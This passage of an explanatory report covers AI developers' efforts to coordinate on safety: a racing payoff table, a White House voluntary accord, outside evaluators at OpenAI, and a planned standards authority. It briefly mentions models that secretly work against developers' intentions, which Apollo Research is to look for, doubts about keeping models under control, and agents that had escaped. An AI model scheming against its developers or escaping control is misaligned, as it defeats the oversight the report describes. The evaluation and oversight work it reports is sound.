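| Developer slows down | +$2 billion | −$5 billion |
| Developer races | +$3 billion | 0 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be $2 billion better off if they slowed down together. A promise to slow down isn't enough, because each would gain by breaking it. They would need a way to check on each other and punish cheating, and the signatories asked governments to provide that policing.

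On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers first bring in independent evaluators and give them the kind of access that employees have. Coordination across the industry would follow, and then cooperation between countries. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he cited the OpenAI break-in as a sign that existing safeguards were inadequate. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, backed the call the same day.

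Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for the others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's commitment put mild pressure on OpenAI, which would have looked careless if it had refused outside evaluators after its rival publicly accepted them. But Amodei has no power to make Altman accept evaluators or keep them.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the appeals to government by ruling out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, questioned the companies' sincerity, pointing out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. However, AI Central notes that OpenAI had also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

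It's also hard to say how much fear of a rival's accident motivated the appeals. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved how to keep models under control well enough to go on at full speed for much longer. He was worried about what the models might next do to everyone, whether or not OpenAI's business suffered. On 4 June, more than a month before the break-in, Anthropic had called for a mechanism to pause AI development worldwide.

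### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team verify its internal controls, submit to an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Zuckerberg, who also signed, stressed at the ceremony the need to convince the public that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

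Trump said the companies would "self-police", but none of them agreed to police another, in the sense used for INPO. Google's auditor will have no role at Meta, and Meta cannot object if that auditor is lenient. When signed, the 308-word text set no deadlines, named no auditors and provided no penalties. The FTC's investigation came to light a day later (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), so signing did not spare Anthropic and OpenAI further scrutiny.

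On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. These commitments are easier to check than the original text, but a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

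The accord could be counted as a loss that one developer's accident imposed on the rest, though probably a small one. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, must now pay for an auditor. But AI Central argues that the leading developers already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that the accord may benefit them. The signatories agreed that its measures might later become law, in which case smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build from scratch what the signatories already have.

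The safety rules that followed Three Mile Island cost every reactor owner money and won none of them customers. If AI Central is right, a new AI safety rule can cost an established developer $50 million and still pay for itself by keeping a competitor out of the market. Established developers would then have less to fear from a collective backlash, and less reason to prevent an accident that might cause one. AI Central's argument doesn't explain why Zuckerberg and Huang, who lead two of the richest companies in the world, opposed stronger regulation.

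### Outside evaluators

In November, the same week California sued, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes unusually deep access. Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased model versions, and may question the engineers responsible.

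Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and will judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults while a model is still in training. Its work is mainly for those researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

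INPO's inspectors had comparable access to power plants, but INPO answered to the other utilities, whereas these evaluators have agreements with the company they examine. OpenAI chose them and says the accord was part of its reason for letting them in. Anthropic will learn what they find only if they publish it. If METR reported that a training run was dangerous, OpenAI's rivals would have no part in its managers' decision about what to do. Public reports could still embarrass the company, as Pate's ratings embarrassed utility executives, and would reach customers and regulators as well as competitors.

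### The planned standards authority

A plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint body comes closer to policing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. They therefore went ahead without the government supervision that Hassabis had included in his July plan. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

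The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require. If auditors had to keep the authority's approval to stay in business, a developer could no longer simply hire the most lenient one. Developers would then have an indirect say in how well auditors inspected their rivals, which neither the accord nor OpenAI's agreements provide.

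In September the founders had not yet decided whether the authority would test models itself, how membership would work or which developers it would cover. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes create such bodies mainly to answer public concern.

The authority might also conflict with antitrust law, though Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials see little need for a special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical warnings about cyberattacks.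 Developers could probably rely on similar reasoning to share details of how their agents had escaped.

An agreement to slow down is riskier because a court could treat it as a deal among competitors to restrict output, and Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions only partly protect it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," and his agency is also investigating two of the three founders. A developer that proposed to punish a rival for training too fast would have to expect his scrutiny.

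Under the plans as of September, Meta and many developers of open-weight models would be left out of the first round of evaluations, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. The authority would begin with the three companies that had asked for it. Meta, whose chief executive had resisted both a common slowdown and a government regulator, would for the time being answer only to the auditor it hired.
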